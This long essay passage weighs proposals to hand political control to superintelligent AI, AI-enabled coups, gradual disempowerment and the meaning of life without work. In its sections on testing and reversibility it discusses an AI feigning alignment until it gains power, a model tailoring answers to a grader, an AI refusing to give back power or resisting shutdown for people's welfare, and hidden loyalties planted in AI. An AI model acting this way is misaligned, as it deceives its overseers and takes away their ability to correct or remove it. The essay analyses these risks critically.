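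People already let AI make some decisions. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *Being Against Handoverism* that his coding assistant is making decisions as he writes. But he can close the program whenever he likes, and nobody else has to accept its choices.

### Five proposals, from a guardian to a god

Alexander's essay offers five versions of handover. In order of increasing AI control, they are Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. In God, the simplest version, people would build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it was fully aligned, and then ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo and Parekh think Alexander likes this version best.

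The other names suggest roughly the arrangements below, although each could take several forms.

| Proposal | What the AI decides | What people keep | How they could take power back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | Whether somebody is overthrowing the constitution, and how to stop them | Ordinary politics | Abolish its role by amending the constitution, if it accepts the amendment |
| President Claude | Whatever a president decides | Elections, courts and a legislature | Vote it out or impeach it |
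| Parliament of Angels | The laws | Private life, and perhaps the choice of members | Replace the members, if people still elect them |
| Night Watchman | What counts as violence or catastrophe, and whom to stop | Everything else | Use a procedure that its designers built in |
| God | Anything it chooses to | Whatever it leaves them | Ask it |

The night watchman belongs next to God because it would be hard to remove, even though it only stops violence and decides far less from day to day than a president. It has to be able to defeat any army, or it couldn't prevent a war, so it could also defeat an army that came to remove it. A president relies on officials and soldiers who can refuse an order, and its term runs out. An AI with a narrow job may therefore be harder to dismiss than one with a broad job.

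Turkey's history gives reason to doubt that the Kemalist version is as modest as it sounds, though it sounds the most modest of all. Turkey's army long regarded itself as the guardian of the secular republic that Kemal Atatürk founded. In 1980 it overthrew an elected government, and the generals had a new constitution written before they allowed elections again in 1983. The leader of the coup stayed on as president until 1989. A guardian that decides when the constitution is in danger can end up rewriting it. Even an AI with no desire to rule would also have to decide whether an unwelcome amendment was a lawful change or an attack.

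The limits of a night-watchman AI's job would also be hard to define. The name comes from political philosophy, where a night-watchman state, of the kind Nozick defended, does little more than protect people from force, theft and fraud. A superintelligent version would also have to prevent engineered plagues, and probably rival superintelligences. To stop somebody from making a virus in a garage, it would need to know a good deal about what people do in private. It would have to decide whether a cult that frightens its members into staying is committing violence, and whether a country that builds a large computer for weather forecasting is risking catastrophe. Even if it answered each question sincerely, its role could grow enormously over a century.

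People could try to give the watchman an off switch, but a would-be conqueror would use it before doing anything else. Instead, the watchman's authority could expire every ten years unless a large majority renewed it. People would then get their power back by doing nothing, which is easier than organising a revolt. The day of expiry would be dangerous, because anyone waiting to start a war would know the date. It might be safer for the authority to expire one region or one power at a time, so that people could see what happened and restore it if necessary. This works only if the watchman obeys the expiry date, and no human force could make it do so.

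Teslo found it hard to get any concrete account of what handing over control would look like in practice. Teslo considers the most concrete one available to be *AI 2040*, a proposal by several prominent members of the AI safety community.

### Who would have to agree?

Teslo, a scientist and writer, begins her essay with a man who builds AI at one of the big companies. He told her that he didn't want a superintelligence to rule humanity but could see no other possibility once one existed. He added that being ruled by one would still be much better than everyone dying. She found this striking because it came from someone helping to build the technology rather than from one of its fringe opponents.

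She estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies supports some version of handover, and that support is higher among people in core roles inside the companies. Both estimates are her impressions from conversations, not survey results. They include both people who would welcome a benevolent ruler and people who, like the man she met, are resigned to one.

Ruxandra Teslo's main objection is that most of humanity has never been asked whether it wants a superintelligent ruler. She struggles to see what democracy would mean once people no longer decided society's direction, and the promised utopia looks to her more like a dystopia. She also asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent. According to EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026), she adds that a permanent transfer of authority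 could stop later generations from making their own choices.

A handoverist might answer the first part of this by holding a referendum. If 80% of the world's adults voted for President Claude, it would have more explicit consent than nearly any existing government. But within about forty years, most people alive would have been born after the vote. If the AI had made the original voters live much longer, they might instead outvote the newcomers for centuries. Constitutions also bind people who never agreed to them, but this is tolerable because the living can amend them. A permanent handover would therefore be much harder to justify by referendum than one that later voters could cancel.

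The objection also applies to keeping things as they are. Nobody asked most of humanity whether a few companies should build superintelligence, or whether to go without the cures it might bring. A person with Parkinson's disease could complain that he was dying because other people wanted to keep governing themselves. Still, people who decide against handing over power this year can change their minds next year, which they could not do after a permanent handover.

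Despain Zhou goes further than Teslo and denies that there is anything for an AI to be perfectly aligned with. If each person is a coalition of competing wills, nobody has a single set of informed wishes that an AI could work out and act on, and humanity as a whole certainly doesn't. He also thinks that everybody who seeks power puts their own interests first, whatever they say about other people's. Some leaders have given up power they could have kept, but a plan for handing over control of the world can't depend on finding such a leader.

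Despain Zhou's argument is strongest against God, which would have to settle every conflict by its own judgment. It is much weaker against an AI president whom voters can dismiss, because elections leave some voters dissatisfied but give them another chance to win. He objects above all to a *permanent* peace with permanent losers, so his reasons count more against a handover that nobody can reverse than against giving an AI a job. He would probably reject this distinction, since he doesn't want to "outsource" his own mind or his society's to a machine at all.

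He does imagine one way people could regain control. He suggests that if enough of them write passionately about what they want, the machine might remember their words and let them decide again. That could happen, but only if the machine were still benevolent.

### Checking good will in advance

Alexander's condition for God is that people determine "to our own satisfaction" that the AI is fully aligned. People can be satisfied and still be wrong, since an AI that wanted power might behave well until it had some. What the tests could reveal therefore matters a great deal.

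Suppose that before any testing, the AI has an 80% chance of being sincere and a 20% chance of pretending. A sincere AI passes every test. If each test has an even chance of catching a pretender, and the tests are independent, an AI that passes five of them is about 99% likely to be sincere. If all five tests miss the same pretenders, the first raises the figure to about 89% and the other four add nothing. If a pretender can always tell when it is being tested, the figure stays at 80% however many tests are run. Running more tests is therefore less useful than finding one the AI can't recognise, or examining its reasoning directly.

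In experiments by Højmark and colleagues, a model changed its answer to suit a grader, which gives some reason to worry about recognition. The model was seeking approval, not power, but an examiner would want to know which of these motives had produced a good answer.

The proposals differ in how much people could learn about the AI from experience. An AI president makes decisions every day, and voters can compare the results with what it promised. A Kemalist AI might do nothing for fifty years, which would be weak evidence of how it would behave in a real constitutional crisis, the only time it would have much power. God would have no trial period unless people gave it smaller jobs first, and an AI that was only pretending to be benevolent would also behave well in those.

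Even an accurate test covers only the version of the AI that was tested. A superintelligence would probably design its own successors, or at least improve itself. If each redesign had a 99% chance of preserving its good will, the chance of preserving it through fifty redesigns would be only about 60%. A careful AI might do far better than 99%, and it might correct its mistakes. But people would be relying on it to notice them, since they could no longer follow the work themselves.

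Real good will could also make it harder to take power back. Suppose an AI has run a country's hospitals for twenty years, and the voters decide they want human managers again. The AI correctly predicts that the change will cause 50,000 more deaths a year. If it cares only about people's welfare, it has a strong reason to delay, campaign against the change or refuse, so it might hold on to the hospitals just as a selfish AI might. In the off-switch game, too, an AI that cares only about people's welfare can have a reason to resist being switched off.

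To make the handover reversible, people would need an AI that gives up power even when it thinks doing so is a mistake. This willingness can conflict with kindness. The AI could reasonably warn the voters about the deaths, publish its forecast and offer to help train the new managers, but it would then have to let them take over.

### Who instructs the AI?

An AI that always gives up power on request raises another problem, because somebody has to make the request. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could use AI to seize power. As in the more familiar story of AI takeover, humanity develops superhuman AI and the AI seizes power, but it does what the small group wants instead of being misaligned and acting for itself. Davidson and colleagues consider coups about as important a risk as takeover and much more neglected.

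Coups are difficult today partly because they need many people's cooperation. A general who wants to rule has to persuade soldiers and officials to carry out his orders, and any of them may refuse or warn somebody. If AI does their work, the general only needs to control the AI.

Davidson and colleagues identify three ways AI could enable a coup. Leaders could openly make an AI workforce loyal to themselves instead of to the law or the institution they lead. Someone could build a hard-to-detect secret loyalty into an AI, so that it serves the public for years and then obeys one man. Or a few people could have sole access to AI with abilities useful in a coup, such as planning or hacking. They focus mainly on the seizure of a single country, but they think someone who wanted to rule the world might start with a coup in the country leading in AI.

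Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, explains why autocrats would find this attractive. A dictator needs generals and police chiefs, but the able ones are the most likely to overthrow him, so he often appoints loyal but mediocre people and the state is run badly. Gunitsky and Bruce Schneier argue that AI offers a way to avoid this choice, either by watching subordinates more closely, for instance by flagging a change in an official's spending, or by replacing them.

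Monitoring would also make it harder for ordinary people to organise against a ruler. Despain Zhou reports that the model Claude Fable 5.2 can often identify him from essays he has never published, and even from his side of a chatbot conversation after ten or twelve messages. He concludes that he can no longer write anonymously. Someone who wrote a pamphlet calling for the return of human government could not stay anonymous either, if the AI's controllers wanted to identify them.

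A dictator who replaces all his henchmen with one AI might regret it. He would have only one subordinate who could betray him, but it would be more capable than all the henchmen put together. Gunitsky retells Stanisław Lem's fable about a robot king who trusts nobody, kills his ministers and relatives, and has himself extended mechanically until he fills his whole capital. Then he falls asleep, and his dreams start plotting against him. The danger to the dictator doesn't help his subjects much.

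Davidson and colleagues discuss three remedies: rules for the legitimate use of AI, technical measures to enforce them, and giving several parties the means to prevent a coup. The power to dismiss an AI ruler might be shared in a similar way. Suppose five officials hold keys to it, and each has an independent 10% chance of giving in to a usurper. If any one key is enough, the usurper has about a 41% chance of getting control. If he needs all five, his chance is only one in 100,000, but then a single official could block a legitimate request to take power back. If each has a 10% chance of blocking it, at least one will do so about 41% of the time. If three of the five keys are required, each risk is about 0.9%.

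| Keys needed | Chance that a usurper gets control | Chance that officials block a legitimate request |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

These figures assume that the officials decide independently. They wouldn't if one president had appointed them all, or if they all took advice from the AI whose removal they were considering.

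Handing over control concentrates a great deal of power in one place, which makes it more tempting for someone to capture the superintelligence. Whoever wrote its instructions could add a sentence in their own favour to "please arrange the world as you see fit". A parliament of many AIs might be harder to capture, but not if every member were a copy of the same model with the same hidden loyalty.

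### When nobody needs human labour

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without a coup, a lie or any decision to hand it over. Economies, cultures and states have served human interests fairly well partly because they couldn't run without people. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people's interests, even if every AI does exactly what its owner tells it to.

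If a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's work, a general strike quickly threatens its budget, so it has to negotiate. If machines came to produce nearly everything, and those taxes fell to 5% of revenue, the government could ignore the same strike for years. People could still vote, but they would have lost much of what deters a government from cancelling an election.

Each loss can lead to others. A company that replaces its staff with AI makes more money, and can spend some of it lobbying for laws that suit AI companies. Those laws make it cheaper to replace more staff. A company that refuses to join in may lose customers to one that does. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, writing under the name roon, who already sees something like this happening. According to roon, an organisation ends up speeding AI along and "giving more of oneself to it", whatever its original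 goal.

Culture may be changing in the same way. Despain Zhou recognises Claude's style in videos, emails and conference slides, and calls this a great loss of individuality. His evidence is anecdotal, and people have always copied fashionable writers. But if one model drafts what millions of people say, its style can spread without anyone choosing it, and people who wanted to take back control from the model would be using its words to say so.

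A handover that was reversible at first could also become harder to reverse as people gradually lost the skills to take over. Suppose a country automates air traffic control and stops training humans to do it. If controllers work for forty years and their ages are evenly spread, half will have retired after twenty years and all after forty. The law might still let voters dismiss the AI, but there would be nobody to guide the planes. The country could prevent this by paying people to keep practising, as armies do in peacetime. But it would have to keep paying for decades for skills that seemed useless, in every field it might want to take back.

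The economic argument doesn't prove that people will lose their influence. Pensioners have plenty of political power in rich democracies, although most of them no longer work. Norway is still a democracy, although it earns a lot from oil, which takes few workers to produce. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and pensioners have working relatives and long-established rights. Both cases suggest that good institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them if they are in place early enough, but they don't show what happens when nobody's work is needed.

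One advantage of a slow process is that people can measure it. Mowshowitz mentions that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, has warned about handoff. Apollo wants AI companies to report to the government how much of their own development work they have automated. These reports wouldn't stop the process, but they would let the government see how far it had gone.

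### Are the alternatives any better?

Mowshowitz dislikes handover and thinks most AI companies know that people don't want it, but he knows of no better plan except not building superintelligence. Every other alternative he has seen either involves something worse or is so unstable that it would fall apart. He thinks companies that talk about doing "something democratic" are hoping that somebody, perhaps a wiser AI, will think of a plan later.

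As an alternative, the computer scientist Boaz Barak wants humans to stay in control by using AIs to monitor other AIs. Trustworthy AIs would stay ahead of untrustworthy ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. According to Mowshowitz, Barak accepts that the world isn't on course to achieve this, and that achieving it would require a limit on how fast AI progresses, which he doesn't know how to set or enforce. Mowshowitz praises Barak's post but thinks the proposal amounts to gradually improving today's methods and hoping for the best.

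Parekh prefers billions of AIs working for eight billion people to one or two AIs that run everything. It would be harder for anybody to capture billions of AIs, and a person who disliked her AI could change it. But if they were all copies of three or four models, they could share the same faults, and whoever updated the models could change every copy overnight. The AIs would also need rules for settling their owners' disputes. If an AI made and enforced those rules, it would have much of the power that Parekh wants to avoid. If humans did, they would have to understand disputes between minds much faster than their own.

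Mowshowitz's argument is a serious challenge to critics such as Teslo, who give better reasons against handover than for any particular alternative. But he compares the alternatives with a handover that works. Handover could be unstable too, since the AI's good will might not survive its redesigns and the wrong people might gain control of it. If every plan is fragile, it makes sense to prefer one whose failures people could survive and correct. Trying to keep many AIs in check has no clear advantage over handover in this respect, because failure might end in catastrophe. Waiting does have an advantage, although Bostrom would point out that people die in the meantime.

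A decision not to build superintelligence would also be hard to sustain, because every country able to build one would have to keep refusing. The engineer Teslo met thought it was already too late to stop. Teslo also found people in the industry who want some outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop themselves. Their sense of inevitability is serious evidence of how competition feels from inside. But if competition is so fierce that nobody can stop, it will also leave little time to check that an AI is fully aligned before putting it in charge, so anyone who thinks competition makes handover unavoidable has a reason not to expect it to go well.

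Going more slowly is an option between stopping AI development and racing ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that Amodei has published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with five things he thinks AI legislation should include and some steps Anthropic has taken by itself. A slower pace would give people more time to test AIs and decide what they want to keep, but it wouldn't by itself settle who should be in charge at the end.

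### What the companies say

On November 25, 2026, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Axios said executives elsewhere were increasingly pushing back. Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had spoken in favour of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

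Amodei replied the same day that he did not believe people should surrender free will to AI, and that it was absurd to suggest he did. He wrote that a constant theme of his essays was the need for AI "to be governed by legitimate democratic processes." He also distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). Axios stood by its story.

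Mowshowitz calls the Axios framing uncharitable at best and found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The closest thing to a counterexample he could find was a 2023 Anthropic slide, which he doubts went through full company approval. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) quotes the slide, which became public during a lawsuit and describes the company's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box." One old slide is poor evidence of what Amodei believes, though it shows that someone at the company was once willing to use the phrase.

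Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that Amodei's support for handover can reasonably be inferred from his writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Parekh mentions one of them, co-founder Tom Brown, who said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff". Brown may expect this without wanting it, and Amodei may not share his view. Jan Leike, formerly of OpenAI, has also rejected the claim that there is a "silent consensus" for handover.

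Lovely argues that nobody voted for a project to build machines that replace people, and that nobody would given the chance, so a company can't pursue it and also claim to believe in democratic control. This objection applies whatever Amodei privately thinks. But it is hasty, because elected governments have let companies develop AI and could pass laws to stop them. The objection is stronger if the companies move faster than any legislature can.

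Amodei's denial is also narrow. He rejects surrendering free will, which hardly anybody proposes in those words. A democratic process could itself choose President Claude, and he doesn't say whether he would think that a mistake. Altman and Wang leave similar questions open. Nearly everyone can agree that humans should stay in charge and still disagree about whether a person who approves ten thousand AI decisions a day is in charge. Altman's and Wang's companies also compete with Anthropic, and Mowshowitz suspects that much of the talk of "top AI executives" is really a message from OpenAI.

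THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) describes a more specific code, which Microsoft drafted for its own models. The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and it must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. An AI that followed this code would give the hospitals back to the voters, provided its instructions came from them. When Microsoft published the draft in September, it had not yet used it in training. It plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

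The code covers what a model should do when an authorised person tells it to stop. Who is authorised matters just as much. If only the company can switch the model off, voters who want to take power back from an AI government will have to persuade the company first.

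## What would people do with their time, and do they want this future?

People who kept the power to dismiss a superintelligence would still have to find ways to use the time it freed. The premise of worth is that they would use it to live good lives. Official statistics give a rough idea of how much time an AI would free, but it is harder to know what would make that time worth having.

### Six more hours a day

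The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) telephoned about 6,100 Americans aged 15 and over and asked each to go through the previous day. In 2025, people spent an average of 3.32 hours a day on paid work and commuting, 1.99 on household jobs such as cooking and cleaning, and 0.69 on shopping and appointments, counting everybody and all seven days of the week. An AI that did all of this would free six hours a day, or 42 hours a week. People already have about five hours of leisure a day, so they would have about eleven.

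| Group | Paid work | Chores and shopping | Hours freed | Leisure now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone aged 15 and over | 3.32 | 2.68 | 6.00 | 5.16 |
| Men | 3.82 | 2.19 | 6.01 | 5.58 |
| Women | 2.84 | 3.15 | 5.99 | 4.76 |
| Ages 15 to 19 | 0.71 | 1.09 | 1.80 | 5.66 |
| Ages 35 to 44 | 4.83 | 2.70 | 7.53 | 3.89 |
| Ages 75 and over | 0.26 | 3.55 | 3.81 | 7.39 |
| Employed adults with a child under 6 | 5.30 | 2.05 | 7.35 | 3.18 |
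| Adults without a job or children at home | 0.13 | 3.43 | 3.56 | 7.32 |

Men and women would gain almost exactly the same amount of time, but most of the men's gain would come from paid work, while slightly more than half of the women's would come from chores and shopping. Working parents of small children would gain twice as much as adults with neither a job nor children at home. Teenagers spend nearly three and a half hours a day on education, so they would gain little unless the AI also made school pointless.

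The six-hour figure is too high for anyone who likes gardening and would keep doing it. It also leaves out childcare, on which adults with a child under six spend 2.3 hours a day. Many parents would happily let a machine change nappies but would want to read the bedtime story themselves.

Americans spend half their leisure time watching television. People without jobs have two and a half more hours of leisure a day than people with jobs, and they spend about 95 minutes of that extra time watching television and only seven minutes socialising. This is a poor guide to a world without work, because many people without jobs are old, ill or looking for work. Still, it gives no reason to assume that people with more free time would spend it socialising. Between 2015 and 2025, average time spent socialising fell from 41 minutes a day to 35, while time spent on games and leisure computing rose from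 25 to 37.

### Would good experiences be enough?

A superintelligence could fill the extra hours with pleasure. Nozick devised a well-known thought experiment to test whether pleasure would be enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes his 1989 version, in which you can connect yourself for life to a machine that gives you any experiences you like, such as writing a great poem or being loved. Once connected, you forget that you chose it. Everyone else can connect too, so nobody needs you to stay behind, and the machine's owners are "friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy".

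If all that mattered was how life feels from the inside, everyone should connect to a machine that simulates any experience they want. Most people say they wouldn't. Many philosophers have concluded that people want to do things, not just experience doing them. If so, an AI couldn't make up for a nurse's lost job by giving her vivid dreams of saving patients.

Later experiments weakened this conclusion. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they had been living in such a machine all along and could now leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% of those told nothing about their real lives wanted to return to them. That fell to 13% among people told that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and only 50% of those told that they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco wanted to return. De Brigard concluded that people mostly prefer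 whatever life they already have, a tendency called status quo bias.

His samples were small. The 13% was three people out of 24, according to *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013), which reports a more careful study. Weijers gave each first-year philosophy or marketing student one of seven versions of the story. In Nozick's original version, 66 of 79 students (84%) chose reality. In another version, students advised a stranger who had already spent half his life in the machine and had most of his best experiences there. Of the 77 who answered, 55% chose the machine, which is too close to an even split in a sample that size to show that a majority would.

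The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that about a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons that the story rules out, such as that the machine might break down. In a later study, philosophers made such mistakes about as often as other people.

Status quo bias may not be the whole explanation. Someone who leaves the machine loses everyone he thought he knew, and someone who enters it leaves his real friends behind, so people might refuse in both cases out of loyalty to the people in their lives. An experiment by Hindriks and Douven fits this explanation. When they replaced the machine with a pill that would make people feel wonderful but leave them in the real world, the share who accepted rose from 29% to 53%.

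A world with a benevolent superintelligence would be more like the pill than the experience machine, because people's friends and surroundings would be real. Nozick's worry would apply if the AI secretly arranged people's successes. For example, a novelist whose readers were all simulations would be in an experience machine without having chosen to be.

### Games, skill and growth

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits argued that people in utopia would play games. He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles." A golfer could get the ball into the hole most quickly by carrying it there, but she accepts rules against doing so because without them there would be no golf. By this definition, a man who builds his own house when a machine could supply one instantly is playing a game, and so is a scientist who works on a problem whose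 answer is already on file.

Chess supports Suits's view. Computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, but millions of people still play because they want to find the move themselves. Games therefore preserve difficulty and skill even when a machine is better at everything, but they don't preserve usefulness. A nurse could become superb by practising on dummies for the rest of her life, but no patient would be better off.

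Suits recognized that people might not want a life of only games. Near the end of his book, the Grasshopper has a vision in which the builders and scientists of utopia decide that such a life is hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better and that solved problems need solving again, and finally they outlaw the computers.

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher argues that most jobs are bad enough for us to welcome their disappearance, but that the machines that replace workers may also take over science, politics and charity. People could try to keep up by merging with the machines. Danaher prefers what he calls a virtual utopia, in which people stop trying to matter to the wider world and devote themselves to games, crafts and friendships where little is at stake. No headset is needed, and a chess club would count. The skill and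 kindness people showed there would be real. De Brigard points out in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) that some users of the online world Second Life already find meaning in it.

But Second Life users can log off and go to a council meeting. In Danaher's utopia, they could still attend, but a machine would already have worked out the right decision. Yudkowsky disliked Banks's Culture for a similar reason: its Minds have all the important roles. Danaher could answer that most people have never had an important role in history and many have lived well. That is true, but nearly all of them were important to somebody, if only because a family would have gone hungry without them.

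Yudkowsky's own answer, which he called fun theory, starts from the worry that people who live for thousands of years will run out of things to enjoy. He finds it sad that a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* edits his own mind to love carving table legs, and then carves hundreds of thousands of them. He thinks a game stays fun while players can still learn something new from it, which is why adults don't play noughts and crosses. Smarter people can enjoy harder games, so he wants people to become more intelligent, but slowly enough to enjoy each stage. He also thinks people with dull work need better work rather than idleness, since no one would buy a computer game that opened by telling them they had won.

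Fun theory deals well with boredom, but after enough growth the nurse might find her old friends as limited as we find toddlers, unless they had all grown at the same speed. By the thousandth year, she might have so little in common with the person who made the wish that it would be odd to say her wish had come true. Fun theory also doesn't give her anyone who needs her, and a superintelligence would already have solved any problem she was clever enough to enjoy.

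### When there is no practical reason to do anything

Most older utopias were "shallow" in Bostrom's sense, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. People still got sick, for example, but everyone had free, high-quality health care. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom imagines that technology has removed the problems themselves. He calls the result "post-instrumental" because nobody has to make an effort for any practical purpose.

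He separates two losses that people easily confuse. The first is the loss of jobs, which he thinks a better culture of leisure could largely repair. Schools could teach children to enjoy conversation, nature and art instead of preparing them for office work. The second is the loss of practical reasons for doing anything, even leisure activities. Someone who jogs to stay fit could take a pill instead, and someone who studies Spanish to talk to her neighbours could have the language put into her brain. Shopping becomes pointless if the AI knows better than you which lamp you will like. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* adds parenting, since a child might be better off with an AI nanny that is "flawed in all the right ways".

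*Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024) calls this an "existentialist" threat, as opposed to the existential one in Bostrom's earlier book on superintelligence. The threat affects the five hours of leisure people already had as well as the six hours in the time budget.

Bostrom lists five things that could still make life good. The first is pleasure, which technology could make far more intense. The second is the quality of experience in a wider sense, such as understanding something deep or seeing something beautiful. The third is activities that people find worth doing in themselves. The fourth is artificial purposes, which are goals people adopt to have something to strive for. For example, a climber might set herself the goal of reaching a summit without help, which by definition no machine can do for her. The fifth is people's ties to each other and to their traditions. If your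 father wants you to speak at his funeral, an AI's speech wouldn't be what he asked for, even if it were better than yours.

The first two are open to Nozick's objection, since a machine could supply both. Artificial purposes raise Suits's problem again. People may also find it hard to care about a goal when they know they chose it only to have one, although Bostrom notes that they could alter their minds to make themselves care, as Egan's carver does.

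Ties to other people seem the most promising source of reasons to act, because AI can't remove those reasons by becoming more capable. A superintelligence can't be your daughter, however well it behaves. In April 2026, Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* asked voters how people should earn a living and have a purpose if AI kept doing more of the work. Nearly 1,000 answered in their own words, and human connection and care was one of the main themes. But these reasons last only as long as the other person cares who does the thing. Lonely people would have few of them, and others might lose them as their friends found AI company easier. The nurse's patients may want her smile but would probably still choose the machine to insert the needle.

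Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* quotes reviewers who complained that Bostrom's book surveys every possible answer and then stops abruptly without choosing one. Perhaps no single answer would suit everybody. A monk, a climber and a grandmother could each have a good life in this world for different reasons. People who most wanted to be useful would find it hardest.

### What happens when people can work less

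*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on the closest thing to an experiment on money without work, a trial that OpenResearch organised in Texas and Illinois. In the trial, 1,000 people chosen at random received $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. Another 2,000 received $50 a month for comparison. All were between 21 and 40 and had low incomes. Their households had earned about $29,900 on average in 2019, so $1,000 a month was a rise of roughly 40%.

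In the surveys, the recipients worked 1.3 fewer hours a week, and their partners cut their hours by about as much. Vivalt and colleagues combined surveys with official records and found that recipients were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job. Leisure grew more than any other use of time. Recipients spent no more time on childcare, exercise or improving their skills, and the results were precise enough to rule out even small increases. They spent about as much time with other people as before. More of them talked of starting a business, but hardly any more started one.

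They felt better in the first year, but by the second and third years their well-being had returned to the comparison group's level. Vivalt told CBS News that if people value the extra free time and it improves their lives, "that's positive."

The result is mild evidence against expecting people freed from work either to become painters and volunteers or to collapse. But the trial freed only about 3% of the 42 hours a week that an AI doing all the work and chores would free. Recipients also knew that the payments would end, so giving up a job for good would have been reckless.

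Unemployment frees a lot of time, but it usually makes people miserable. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory had closed. The villagers had far more time to read, yet they borrowed only about half as many library books as before. Poverty was part of the reason, but probably not all of it. Winkelmann and Winkelmann (1998) followed the same Germans over several years and found that losing a job lowered their life satisfaction by much more than the lost income could explain.

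Ruan (2026) plausibly argues in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that a job also organises people's time and gives them status, company and an identity, so losing paid tasks is different from losing a valued role. Some of these losses might disappear if nobody had a job. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) found that long-unemployed Germans became more satisfied with life when they officially retired. They still had no work, but they were no longer expected to have a job. This suggests that shame causes much of the misery of unemployment, and a world without jobs would presumably have no such shame.

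Studies of retirement give mixed results. People who choose when to retire often do well, while those forced out by illness or redundancy tend to do worse. Retired people can also look back on decades of being useful, and many look after grandchildren while the parents work.

All these people live in a society that runs on human work. The unemployed suffer partly because others are working, and the retired enjoy a rest that others think they have earned. The recipients of $1,000 a month could go back to a job if they got bored, and an employer would need them. Even the aristocrats sometimes cited as proof that people can live well without jobs had estates to run and tenants who depended on them. We can therefore learn quite a lot from this evidence about life without a job, but almost nothing about life in a world where nobody is needed.

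### What people say they want

In November 2026, the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked a representative sample of just over 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies describe as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports the results.

| Future or proposal | Response |
|---|---|
| A world without work | 65% reject it, 20% welcome it, 15% are unsure |
| Humans making all major decisions | 68% want this |
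| A future run by AI | 67% view it negatively |
| Living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% reject it |
| Legal rights for AI | 72% oppose them |
| A button that would stop AI from advancing | 58% would press it |
| Superintelligent AI agents | 45% want none to exist |

Teslo stresses that the people polled were rejecting AI "gone right". She connects this with the risk of extinction, which Anthropic's head of alignment has put above 10%. If she is right about the poll, the companies are asking people to accept that risk for a future most of them don't want, which would weaken Bostrom's argument for taking the risk.

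Optimists about wishes describe a future in which an AI serves and protects people but doesn't rule them, and none of these futures quite matches it. The 68% who want humans to make all major decisions could consistently want the optimists' future too. The answer about work counts more against the optimists, because an AI able to grant most wishes would make most jobs unnecessary even if it ruled nobody.

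That answer seems to conflict with *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026), which reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Most would leave their job if they could keep their full salary. Only a fifth would stay even if offered 120% of their pay to leave, with little difference between low and high earners. Yet just 26% valued their work mainly for the money, while a third mainly valued the work itself, 23% the company and 17% the status.

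Someone can want to quit her job and still want other people to have jobs. If she leaves an office on full pay, she still lives among people who work, can volunteer where she is needed, and can come back. She would lose all of that if everyone's job vanished at once. The respondents may also have doubted that the money would arrive. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* describes an earlier Blue Rose poll of 12,000 Americans, who generally preferred a government guarantee of a job to a guaranteed income. The most popular form of robot ownership among them was an equal share for every citizen.

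*Human Purpose in Peril* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports that 64% of Americans surveyed agreed that AI will undermine our sense of purpose and meaning by "replacing human beings in most tasks". The other 36% agreed that it will let us find greater purpose by "freeing human beings from most routine tasks". The two statements also differ in which tasks AI takes over, so someone who expects it to take over interesting tasks as well as routine ones can hardly choose the second, even if she is cheerful about the prospect.

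The result was much closer when a question offered a middle option. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026) found that 34% of adults expected AI to make it harder for workers to flourish over the next five years, while 26% expected AI to make it easier. Most of the rest presumably expected both effects or neither.

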